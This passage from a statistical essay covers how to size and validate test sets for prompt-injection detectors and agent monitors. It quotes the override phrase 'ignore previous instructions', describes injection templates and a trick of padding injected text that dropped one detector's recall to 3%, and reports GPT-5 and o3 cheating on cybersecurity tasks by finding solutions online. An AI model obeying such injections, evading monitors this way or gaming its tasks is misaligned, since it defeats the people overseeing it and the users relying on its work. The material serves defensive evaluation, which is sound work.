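if it fixes all the versions before testing. For a margin of five points and a 5% chance of error, that is 738 cases for one version and 1,199 for ten. The formula fails if each version depends on the results of the last one. The simplest remedy is a fresh test set for each version, which multiplies the total by T, to 11,983 cases for ten versions. These formulas are cautious because they hold for any recall, but the jump from 1,199 to 11,983 shows how expensive it can be to learn from test results.

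The 2015 paper proposes a less demanding method, the reusable holdout. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains that the team asks its questions through a program that compares the results on the development data and the hidden test data. If the two are similar, the program returns only the development result, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden cases. The guarantee no longer holds once the number of misleading results reaches roughly the square of the number of hidden cases. Such methods also rely on random noise added to the answers. In a category of ten attacks, each attack changes the recall by ten percentage points, so noise large enough to hide the effect of one attack would also hide most of the improvements a team is looking for.

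Heavy reuse of a test set has sometimes done surprisingly little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) discusses new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections on which the field had tuned its models for years. Scores generally dropped, but models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one, with little or no sign of overfitting from reuse. A new test set for handwritten digits gave the same result. The paper explains that the models people test are similar to each other, so testing twenty versions gives far fewer than twenty independent chances of a lucky score.

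This is reassuring for large benchmarks, but it doesn't transfer well to detectors. The image test sets contain thousands of cases, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites evidence that having many classes reduces overfitting, while a detector has only two. A developer who reads ten missed attacks and writes a rule for them also uses much more information than a total score provides.

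### What the remedies cost

A team can start by counting attack mechanisms instead of cases. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections into 444,498 distinct instructions. They sort attacks by how they get a model to obey, with only six classes at the top level. Attacks in one class make the text look as if it came from a more trusted source, and attacks in another disguise it from inspection. An attacker can change the topic, the delivery and much of the wording without changing the mechanism, so thousands of distinct instructions may test a detector in much the same way.

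Six classes are too few to serve as template families, since a detector may catch one kind of forged source and miss another. The more specific techniques within each class are a better guide, but sorting attacks by technique takes human work. When Damianakis and Psounis grouped attacks automatically, the best agreement with their own labels was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. Most attacks also combine several techniques, so the families overlap, and the design effect doesn't account for this overlap.

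A team can count this way using the attacks it already has, but it will usually find that it needs more. To claim a miss rate below 5%, it needs 59 unrelated templates with one attack from each. If ρ is 0.74, it could instead write five attacks from each of 37 templates, 185 in total. That is worth doing only if writing a variant takes almost no work compared with devising a new template.

Holding out whole families of test cases prevents a detector from being tested on templates it learned during training. *PIDS-Bench* puts every rewording and disguised version of an original attack in the same part of its data, so no family appears in both training and testing. The rewordings in the test part are still correlated with each other, and 801 of the 2,070 test injections are machine-made paraphrases. The split also has to follow the original idea rather than the immediate template. Qiu first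 separated templates within each difficulty level, and later found that between 28 and 37 of the original questions had ended up on both sides of the split.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When he held out each dataset in turn, the figure fell to 91.2%. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

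Some detectors pass this kind of test easily. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out, in turn, each of four families of attacks that try to extract an AI system's hidden instructions. Average recall on the unseen family was 99.98%, and the lowest was 99.9%. Each test contained about 1,000 attacks, which is plenty for a claim about that family, but the sample size for a claim about new families is only four. Even if the four were a random draw from all such families, the detector could still fail on up to 53% of the others. A claim that it fails on fewer than 5% of families would require 59 held-out families. Each round also trains a new detector, so the version that a company finally trains on all the families has never been tested on an unseen family.

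Writing fresh attacks after each fix avoids the problem in the marker-phrase example, if their writers don't know about the new rule. But each new test gives the detector another chance to pass by luck. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and none of the fixes helps, it has a 39% chance of catching every attack in at least one of ten fresh 59-case tests. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 104 cases per test, or 1,040 for ten versions.

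A sealed final set needs far fewer cases. Someone outside the team keeps the attacks and tests only the finished detector, so 59 cases are enough for the usual claim. If the detector fails and the team reads the misses, it needs a new set. The keeper can avoid this by revealing only whether the detector passed. *The Generic Holdout* also limits answers to yes or no. As long as the team stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "failed", so the new versions can't depend on the individual attacks. The same 104 cases are then enough for up to ten attempts.

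| Procedure for one category | New attacks needed to claim a miss rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| Sealed set, used once on the finished detector | 59 |
| Sealed set, pass or fail only, up to ten attempts | 104 |
| Fresh set for each of up to ten versions | 1,040 |

All three rows assume that the attacks are independent and that the detector misses none of them. A detector with 99% recall would pass the 104-case test only 35% of the time, and after a failure the team wouldn't know what to fix, so it needs a separate set of attacks to learn from.

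Whoever keeps the attacks also has to keep them secret. *PIDS-Bench* publishes checksums of its files, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. Others can use these to confirm that two teams used the same test, but not to find out whether a developer read the attacks before writing a rule.

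## Whether evidence from one category supports claims about others

A sealed set of 59 attacks supports a claim about one category. Repeating the exercise in ten categories takes 590 attacks, so a team has good reason to ask whether its results on data leaks tell it anything about orders disguised in an encoding. The answer depends on which of four claims it wants to make:

- The detector's average recall across the ten categories is high.
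- Its recall on data leaks, which the team named before the test, is high.
- Its recall is high in every one of the ten categories.
- Its recall is high in these three categories, which the team picked out because they scored best.

### What fifty out of fifty supports

In the hypothetical test of ten categories, catching all fifty cases puts the average miss rate below 5.8%. The bound holds even if the miss rate varies between categories, because for a given average, a perfect score is most likely when every category has the same miss rate.

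This average gives every category the same weight, but attackers may strongly prefer some of them. Catching five out of five data leaks is still compatible with a 45% miss rate on that category. If 60% of real attacks are data leaks, the detector could be missing 27% of all real attacks.

The 45% upper bound on the miss rate for data leaks alone also holds for all ten categories at once. If any category had a higher miss rate, the detector would have had less than a 5% chance of catching all five cases in that category, however well it did in the other nine.

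If a team picks out a detector's best categories after the test, the high scores in those categories may be due to chance. Suppose the detector's true recall is 80% in each of ten categories, and each category has five test cases. Each category then has a 33% chance of a perfect score, so about three will get one on average, and at least one will do so 98% of the time. The team would be wrong to present those categories as the detector's strengths, because its true recall is the same in all ten.

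The 45% bound is also unreliable for categories picked this way. If the detector missed half of the attacks in every category, there would still be a 27% chance that it caught all five tested attacks in at least one category, and the team would then wrongly claim a miss rate below 45% for that category. To keep the chance of this mistake below 5% whatever the true recalls are, the team has to raise the bound from 45% to 65%.

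The table shows how many attacks a team with ten categories needs for each version of the claim "the miss rate is below 5%". The numbers apply only if the detector misses no attacks in the categories that the claim covers.

| Where the miss rate is below 5% | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| On average over the ten categories | 60 (6 in each) |
| In one category named beforehand | 59 |
| In every category | 590 (59 in each) |
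| In whichever categories turn out to have no misses | 1,040 (104 in each) |

Retesting the picked categories often takes less work. If the team writes 59 new attacks for each of its three best categories, 177 in total, luck in the original test no longer matters. If the detector catches all 177, the team can claim a miss rate below 5% in all three categories.

### Correcting for many comparisons

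The 104 comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed chance of error by the number of claims. With ten categories and a total of 5%, each category gets 0.5%, and ln(0.005) / ln(0.95) rounds up to 104. The number of cases needed per category grows slowly with the number of categories, from 90 for five to 135 for fifty and 149 for a hundred.

A team needs the correction if it publishes a separate bound for each category and wants readers to rely on all of them. Each uncorrected 95% bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so with ten of them, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 40%.

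A team can make a single claim that every category meets the limit without correcting for multiple tests, provided it makes the claim only if each category passes its own test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. If the claim is false, at least one category has a miss rate of 5% or more, and that category would pass its 59-case test less than 5% of the time. Requiring the detector to pass the other nine tests as well cannot raise the chance of a false claim.

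However, good detectors often fail these tests. By the earlier calculation, a detector with 99% recall in every category passes all ten zero-miss tests only 0.3% of the time. To raise that to about 90%, the team would have to allow up to six misses per category, which requires 234 cases in each and 2,340 in total.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for evaluating several dangerous capabilities at once, Bonferroni's and Simes's, which is less strict. Both use a p-value for each category. For a category with n catches and no misses, this is 0.95ⁿ, the chance that a detector with a miss rate of exactly 5% would do as well. Simes's test sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. If any of them is small enough, at least one category meets the limit, but the test doesn't show which.

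Yosef Hochberg turned this into a procedure that does name categories, provided that the tests are independent. The more categories fail, the more cases the others need:

| Categories that fail, out of ten | Cases each of the others needs, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 72 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 5 | 94 |
| 9 | 104 |

A team that prepares 72 cases per category can therefore have the detector fail in one category and still make a claim about each of the other nine. A detector with 99.9% recall in every category would have an 85% chance of failing in at most one. With 99% recall, it would fail in about five, and the team would need nearly as many cases as Bonferroni requires.

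All of these corrections make it harder to call a weak category strong. But if the team is looking for weak categories, a correction makes them harder to find. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, make this point about experiments that measure how much an AI model increases people's ability to do harm. They consider it worse to overlook a real increase than to raise a false alarm, and they warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's "can hide real risks". They recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

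Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a detector test much less likely to identify a weak category. Suppose a team has 20 cases in each of ten categories and investigates any category with more misses than a 5% miss rate would plausibly produce. Four misses are enough to start an investigation without a correction, but a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to five. A category with a true miss rate of 20% would then have a 37% chance of being investigated, down from 59% without the correction.

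If all ten categories really had a miss rate of 5%, the uncorrected rule would trigger at least one needless investigation 15% of the time. The team would then run only a few extra attacks, so I would use the uncorrected rule to find weaknesses and the corrected one to claim strengths.

If a category isn't flagged for investigation, that is no evidence that the detector handles it well, since 41% of the time even the uncorrected rule fails to flag the category with a 20% miss rate. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly reject "no significant difference" as proof of safety. They ask for a test showing that any effect lies within limits fixed in advance, as the zero-miss bound does for a miss rate.

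### Partial pooling

A detector's recall on one kind of attack is often reasonable evidence of its recall on another. Partial pooling therefore assumes that the recalls for all categories come from one shared distribution, estimates that distribution from the test results, and uses it as the prior for each category.

The beta distribution, which described template families earlier, can also describe categories. A Beta(a, b) prior counts as a earlier catches and b earlier misses, so after s catches in n cases the estimated recall is

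(a + s) / (a + b + n)

Suppose a new category has only two cases and the detector catches both. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives an estimated recall of 3/4, or 75%. Now suppose the team has tested many other categories thoroughly, and their recalls average 95% with a standard deviation of about five points. A Beta(19, 1) prior matches those figures and raises the estimate to 21/22, or about 95%. With 95% probability, the new category's miss rate is below 63% under the uniform prior and below 13% under the Beta(19, 1) prior.

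Almost none of this improvement comes from the two new cases. The Beta(19, 1) prior counts as 20 earlier cases. Before any test of the new category, it gives an estimated recall of 95% and an upper limit of 15% on the miss rate.

Pooling can still make estimates much more accurate on average. If recalls really do follow Beta(19, 1), the typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) are as follows:

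| Cases per category | Each category on its own | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 59 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

With five cases per category, pooling more than halves the error. But a team that tested no cases in a category and assumed 95% recall would have a typical error of 4.8 points, so the five cases contribute very little to the pooled estimate.

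Pooling also reduces the problem of picking categories after the test. If true recall is 80% in every category, a model that correctly estimates how little recall varies between categories will give estimates close to 80% even for the three with perfect test scores.

Catching fifty cases out of fifty doesn't help the team estimate the spread of the shared distribution or the correlation within template families. The team has to learn the shared distribution from the other categories, which need enough cases, and enough misses, to show how much recall varies among them.

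### Categories unlike the rest

Pooling does worst on a category that differs from the others. If the detector misses both cases in the new category, the Beta(19, 1) prior still gives an estimated recall of 19/22, or 86%. The estimate would fall below 50% only after 19 straight misses. A full model would re-estimate the shared distribution with the new category included, which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

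The shape of the distribution of recall across categories matters as well as its average. Suppose nine categories in ten have 99% recall and the tenth has 60%, perhaps because its attacks use an encoding that the detector handles badly. The average is again 95%. If the detector catches two out of two attacks from a new category, the chance that the category is a weak one is about 4%. With a Beta(19, 1) prior, the same two catches would put the chance that its recall is 60% or lower at only about one in 46,000.

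The team may not be able to tell from its own data which shape is right. If each category has a one in ten chance of being weak, there is a 39% chance that none of nine other categories is weak. Pooled estimates are therefore a poor basis for telling a customer that the detector works on a category with two cases, though they are useful for planning, such as deciding where to test next.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

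Statisticians call models with such a shared distribution hierarchical, and several recent AI evaluations use them. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software for evaluations of this kind. The institute is a government body that tests AI models. In one example, they used 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions to estimate the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains.

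Luettgau and colleagues say that such models give stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per group, and that they need no correction for multiple comparisons because they estimate everything at once. Their examples provide little evidence about categories with five cases. The smallest group in the first two examples has 257 questions, and the third has ten runs per task and model but 11,650 runs in total. The claim about corrections also depends on the shared distribution being roughly right, and a hierarchical model does not guarantee a 5% error rate across categories the way Bonferroni does.

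The prior on how much groups differ matters more when data are scarce. In the first two examples, it assumes that the standard deviation between groups is probably below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. If average recall is 95%, categories one such standard deviation from the average have recall of roughly 94% and 96%. Thousands of questions can outweigh this assumption, as the gap between 47% and 84% shows, but five cases can't. If the other categories fixed the average at 95% and the detector missed all five attacks in a new category, the model would still estimate recall for that category at nearly 95%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before using it, and a team with small categories should do so.

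The third example shows that the shape of the distribution matters in practice. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, models mostly succeeded on either every attempt at a task or none. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, fitted these results better than one that did not. Detectors may behave similarly, catching nearly all cases in the categories they recognise and almost none in the rest.

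Evaluators can also test whether pooling improves predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared how people with language models and people with the internet performed on five tasks. The researchers fitted models that treated the tasks separately and models that partially pooled them. They selected a pooled model by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting. This check is sensible, but it selects for average accuracy, so one unusual category among many will hardly affect the choice.

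Another option is to pool only related categories. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shares information between the subdomains of one domain but treats different domains as independent. It also uses imprecise probability, which replaces a single prior with a range of priors. A team that considered both priors above reasonable would then report an estimated recall between 75% and 95% for the category with two catches, which shows how much the estimate depends on the prior.

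Partial pooling also works within a category. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) pools results across the individual questions of an evaluation and stops repeating a question once its answers are consistent. Some questions therefore get far more runs than others, and the paper recommends partial pooling partly because it handles uneven numbers of runs well.

Deciding which cases belong together is hard. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's statistical toolbox, describes a related kind of statistical model that gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. In its results for 22 language models, the difficulty labels assigned by a science benchmark's creators were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Attack categories that look alike to a security team may likewise have little in common for a detector.

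### An attack collection with 31 labels

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, first posted in April 2026, shows how misleading pooled results can be. Besides its five broad categories, the paper's collection labels each of its 3,479 malicious records with one of 31 attack types. Two labels, "direct" and "indirect", cover 3,393 records, while fifteen labels have only one record each. The table groups the labels by number of records and counts a record as caught if the defence blocked it or referred it to a person.

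| Records per label | Labels | Records | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 717 or 2,676 | 2 | 3,393 | 3,223 | 95% |
| 4 to 6 | 14 | 71 | 66 | 93% |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 53% |

A label with only one record can't support a claim of its own, but the fifteen such labels are informative together. The defence caught eight of them and missed seven. If its recall on these labels were 95%, as it is overall, it would catch eight or fewer only about one time in 200,000. Yet with the Beta(19, 1) prior, each missed label would get an estimated recall of 90%, and the fifteen estimates would average 93%.

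The gap may exist because the defence compares each input with a fixed set of 561 reference texts, and rare types of attack may have few similar texts in that set. The audit doesn't test this explanation. Of the reference texts, 412 also appear word for word in the collection. Among malicious texts that stood alone, the defence caught 92% of those in the reference set and 83% of the others. A better hierarchical model would let recall depend on how common a label is, but a team would have to suspect that connection before building it into the model.

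Even the average recall of 95% depends on how the researchers built the collection. About two thirds of the records are texts inside one of five fixed wrappers, such as an imitation of a tool's output, and most of these texts also appear on their own. The defence caught 86% of malicious texts without wrappers and 98% of the same texts with them, so adding more wrapped copies would have raised the average without any change to the defence. Its recall on distinct texts without wrappers was also 86%.

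### Attacks outside every listed category

A claim about every category covers only the categories on the team's list. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next case will belong to a type that has not yet appeared:

probability of a new type ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of cases so far, and N₁ is the number of types with exactly one case. If a team sorts 200 logged attacks into types and 12 types occur only once, the estimate N₁/N is 12/200, or 6%.

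The formula makes sense if one imagines removing a case from the collection and checking whether its type still appears among the rest. The type will be missing only if that case was its sole example. This is true of 12 of the 200 cases in the team's logs, so 6% of the cases would have been of a type new to a collection containing all the others.

For the audited collection, the estimate is 15/3,479, or 0.43%. The formula assumes that the cases are a random sample of the attacks that occur, but the counts suggest they are not. Eleven labels have exactly five records each, and none has two or three. Random sampling is unlikely to produce that pattern, which would be expected if someone had set out to write or collect five examples of each type. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the 31 labels cover more than 99% of attacks.

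A related Good-Turing formula estimates the combined share of all types seen exactly once as 2 × N₂ / N, where N₂ is the number of types with exactly two cases. Here N₂ is zero, so the formula implies that the fifteen single-record types never occur. Analysts normally smooth the counts to avoid such results, but the formula would still assume a random sample, and this collection was assembled deliberately.

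Copies and inconsistent labels also distort the estimate. Only 945 of the malicious records are standalone texts. If these include all fifteen single-record types, and removing the wrapped copies leaves no other type with just one record, the estimate rises from 0.43% to 1.6%. One of the fifteen labels is a second spelling of "indirect prompt injection", and another appears to duplicate a longer label. Merging both pairs would lower the original estimate from 0.43% to 0.37%.

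A random sample of real attacks would avoid most of these problems. If a team draws 59 attacks at random from its logs and all of them fit its categories, the zero-miss bound puts the share of attacks outside those categories below 5%. The bound applies only to attacks that someone noticed and logged, and only while attackers keep using the same mix of attacks. An attacker who learns which categories the team tested can choose a type outside them.

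## Finding enough rare cases, and the harmless cases beside them

A random sample of 59 attacks from an organisation's own logs makes an excellent test set, but someone has to find the attacks first. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack, a team would have to read about 59,000 sessions, on average, to find 59. At five minutes per session, that is more than two and a half years of full-time work. For a 95% chance of finding at least 59, the team would need to read about 72,000 sessions. If one attack in ten is a data leak, finding 59 data leaks would take about 590,000 sessions on average.

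*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives the general rule that the number of randomly chosen cases a team must label to estimate recall to a given precision is inversely proportional to prevalence. If attacks are ten times rarer, the team must label ten times as many cases. Few teams can label that many, so most search for attacks in likely places or write their own.

### Searching for natural attacks

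In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found matches on 20,350 pages, checked them, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. That is about one page in 124,000, so someone reading pages at random would have had to read more than seven million to find 59 with an injection.

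The collection has little variety for its size. With two smaller sources added, it holds 15,387 injections, but 95% of them come from 54 templates. The most common template, which tells the AI system to return random numbers, accounts for 3,504. A random draw of 59 injections would include about 13 from that template.

The search phrases also determine which attacks end up in the collection. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections are explicit instructions for the model to abandon its task, but searching for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" is a good way to find that kind of attack. A detector that looks for similar phrases would do well on this collection but could still miss attacks worded differently.

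*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a search for refusals by AI agents. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed other clear ones that contained none of these words. The paper suggests running a broader scanner first and checking its results by hand. Someone looking for agents that cheat by searching for answers online could start with every transcript in which the agent used the internet.

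The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did something similar when it developed tools for reviewing transcripts. It started with "overzealous" AI reviewers that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms later but might never learn about behaviour the reviewers missed. A broad filter still misses some cases, so a team that wants to measure recall also has to sample what the filter left out.

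### What spot checks miss

CAISI also warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. On 40 cybersecurity tasks, it identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding a solution online, one such case for o3, and none for nine other models.

CAISI ran the tasks a different number of times for each model. Suppose GPT-5's three cases came from 400 transcripts, ten per task. A reviewer who read 20 randomly chosen transcripts would miss all three cases 86% of the time. The reviewer would have to read 253 of the 400 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

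### Sessions the detector did not flag

The easiest natural attacks to collect are the ones the detector has already flagged. They are useless for measuring its recall, because a test set containing only those attacks will always give a recall of 100%.

Medical researchers call the underlying problem partial verification bias. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) deals with algorithms that search health records for patients with a particular condition. Its remedy is to review every flagged patient and a random sample of the unflagged ones, then scale up the misses in the sample:

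estimated misses = misses in the sample × (unflagged cases / sampled cases)

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 sessions and reviewers confirm 50 of its alerts as real attacks. They also read 3,000 unflagged sessions and find no attacks. The formula gives zero misses and a recall of 100%. But the zero-miss bound for 3,000 cases is 0.1%, or about 100 attacks across the roughly 100,000 unflagged sessions. So the detector may have caught only 50 of 150 attacks, a recall of one third.

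| Unflagged sessions read, no attacks found | Attacks possibly missed (95% bound) | Lowest compatible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 98 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 28 | 64% |
| 20,000 | 13 | 79% |
| 40,000 | 5 | 91% |

Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence use a measure called elusion, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines as the share of positives among the documents that nobody reviewed. In this example, elusion is only 0.1% even though the detector missed two thirds of the attacks.

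If the reviewers find one attack among the 3,000, it represents about 33 attacks in the full set, and the estimated recall drops from 100% to 60%. Estimates this unstable also tend to be too high. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that sample-based estimates of recall are biased because recall is a ratio. If the detector missed 100 attacks, its true recall would be 33%, but the estimates from many such samples would average about 39%.

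A team can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from the sessions that are likely to contain misses, an approach related to importance sampling. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose this for social media platforms, which must report the accuracy of their automated moderation under EU law. A second classifier sorts the unflagged posts into groups by how likely they are to break the rules. People then label a random sample from each group, and each group's results are weighted by its size. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people supply all the labels.

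Wei and colleagues tested the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites. They built a simple keyword filter that was 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The best versions of their method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate how many toxic comments the filter had missed. In that test, 4.1% of the unflagged comments were toxic. They say a rate of around one in 1,000 is more typical. Estimating such a rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 labels with random sampling, and halving that would still leave about 48,000 comments to label.

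### Attacks written for the test

A team that writes its own attacks can put 59 in every category and knows which cases are positive without having to search for them. It can also test a detector before launch, when there are no real sessions to sample. Dubois and colleagues suggest synthetic data as one option when some of the classes a scanner must recognise are rare or missing.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes such a test for a monitor that watches a web-browsing agent for prompt injections. The monitor caught all but one of 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions, in which people deliberately attack a system. If the 77 were independent and representative, the monitor's miss rate could be as high as 6%. But the card also reports that new discoveries in one red-teaming session led OpenAI to raise the monitor's recall, the share of attacks it catches, from 79% to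 99% within a day. A score on built attacks therefore depends heavily on which attacks people have thought of so far.

Language models can now write large numbers of attacks, but these don't always produce enough positives. For a detector of hijacked sessions, an attack counts as a positive only if it succeeds. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 3.77% of its attempts to plant instructions in material that GPT-5.6 Sol read. At that rate, producing 59 hijacked sessions would take about 1,560 attempts. When the attacker sent its instructions directly, as a user would, it succeeded about 0.05% of the time, so 59 successes would take around 118,000 attempts. A team could get more hijacks by using a weaker agent, but that agent might behave differently from the original once hijacked.

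The main objection to built attacks is that they may not resemble real ones. Even a few natural attacks can reveal a serious mismatch. Suppose a detector has 95% recall on built attacks but catches only five of ten natural ones. Bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because a detector with 95% recall on natural attacks would catch five or fewer of ten in only about one in 16,000 such tests.

### Detectors that learned the wrong clues

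Abbasi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how misleading a synthetic test set can be. They audited eleven evaluations and found that none varied the share of attacks in its test set and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. They then ran such a test themselves.

They trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 agent sessions that were all generated by one language model. They then tested the detectors on 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless sessions from AgentDojo, which holds recordings of real AI models using tools in simulated workplaces. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck had not been trained on either benchmark.

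The table shows how often each detector gave a random hijacked session a higher score than a random harmless one. A detector that guesses would do so 50% of the time.

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as session length | 83% | 48% | 74% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 88% | 47% | 80% |
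| Behaviour and order of tool calls | 94% | 51% | 84% |
| Meaning of each step | 99.8% | 48% | 96% |
| Words in the session | 99.9% | 52% | 99.6% |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B (no training) | 86% | 93% | – |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 (no training) | 82% | 93% | – |

None of the five trained detectors did better than chance on AgentDojo, although the same designs could learn to recognise its hijacked sessions when trained on that benchmark (last column).

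The detectors had probably learned patterns that came from how AgentDrift was made. Each type of session has its own template, and the word-based detector's strongest sign of a harmless session was the token "2026". It appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones. AgentDojo's sessions can also be told apart by their wording, since five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and none of the harmless ones.

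An attacker can easily change some of these clues. In AgentDrift, tools tend to return shorter texts in attacked sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected text, recall fell from 77% to 3% for the detector that used behaviour and tool counts.

A team that tested only on AgentDrift would have chosen the word-based detector over AlignmentCheck, which would have been a bad mistake on AgentDojo. But the experiment doesn't show that synthetic data caused the failure, because the two benchmarks also differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a hijack, and AgentDojo's attacks are artificial too. One model, GPT-4o, produced 81% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions. AlignmentCheck's result may also be somewhat inflated, because Meta had already evaluated it on AgentDojo.

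Abbasi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks vary the attack texts and use the same templates for attacked sessions and for harmless sessions that could be mistaken for attacks. A team can go further by running a real agent on each task twice, once with an injection and once without. Both sessions then have the same task and tools, so the detector can't tell them apart by clues unrelated to the attack.

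### How many harmless cases a test needs

A detector with excellent recall is of little use if nearly all its alerts are false. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) traces this warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and writes that the data-mining detectors of that period never became practical because their false-alarm rates were too high.

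The share of alerts that are real depends on prevalence, recall and the false-alarm rate:

precision = prevalence × recall / [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

The first term in the brackets is the share of all sessions that are attacks the detector catches, and the second is the share that are false alarms. Precision is 50% when the two are equal. With one attack in 1,000 sessions and 90% recall, the detector catches attacks in 0.09% of sessions, so its false-alarm rate has to stay below about 0.09% to keep precision above 50%.

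The zero-miss bound also applies to false alarms. To show at 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.09%, a team needs about 3,300 harmless cases with no false alarms. If the detector had flagged none of the 950 harmless e-mails and web pages in the opening example, its precision at this prevalence could still be as low as 22%.

| Prevalence | Harmless cases needed for 50% precision | Harmless cases needed for 90% precision |
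|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 162 | 1,467 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,324 | about 29,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 33,300 | about 299,500 |

These numbers assume 90% recall and a test that allows no false alarms. Allowing a few false alarms, like allowing a few misses, requires more cases but makes the test less likely to reject a good detector.

Harmless cases take much less work to collect than attacks. A team can run the detector on several thousand ordinary sessions and read only those it flags. A few flagged sessions may turn out to be real attacks, which the team should remove from the false-alarm count. Attacks that the detector missed will remain in the sample, but if only one session in 1,000 is an attack, they barely change the false-alarm rate.

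OpenAI tested its Operator monitor on 13,704 harmless screens, and the monitor flagged 46 of them, or 0.34%. On the red-teaming set, its precision (the share of flags that were correct) was 90%. If one screen in 1,000 contained an injection, its precision would be about 23%. An evaluation also has to count harmless cases in the same unit as its claim. If false alarms were independent, a harmless task that took 50 screens would have a 15% chance of at least one interruption.

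Too few harmless cases can leave precision very uncertain. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 88% of AgentDojo's hijacked sessions and 3.8% of its harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 32%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 59%. The interval is wide because the 3.8% is only about 15 of 392 harmless sessions. With Llama 3.3 70B, AlignmentCheck ranked sessions almost as well but flagged 17% of the harmless ones, which would lower its precision to 9.6% at the same prevalence.

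### Which harmless cases to include

The mix of harmless cases matters as well as their number. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector that used behaviour and tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of the hard ones. Its precision at a 2% attack rate, given earlier as 7.6%, therefore depends on which ones the test includes:

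| Harmless cases in the test | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test set | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 3.9% |

Real data also contains hard negatives, which are harmless cases that are easily mistaken for attacks. Khodayari and colleagues' search wrongly matched about 10,700 of 1.2 billion pages, a false-alarm rate of roughly nine in a million. Injections were so rare that these false matches still made up more than half of all matches. They were typically tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Such pages would be good harmless cases for testing a detector because they contain the language of an attack.

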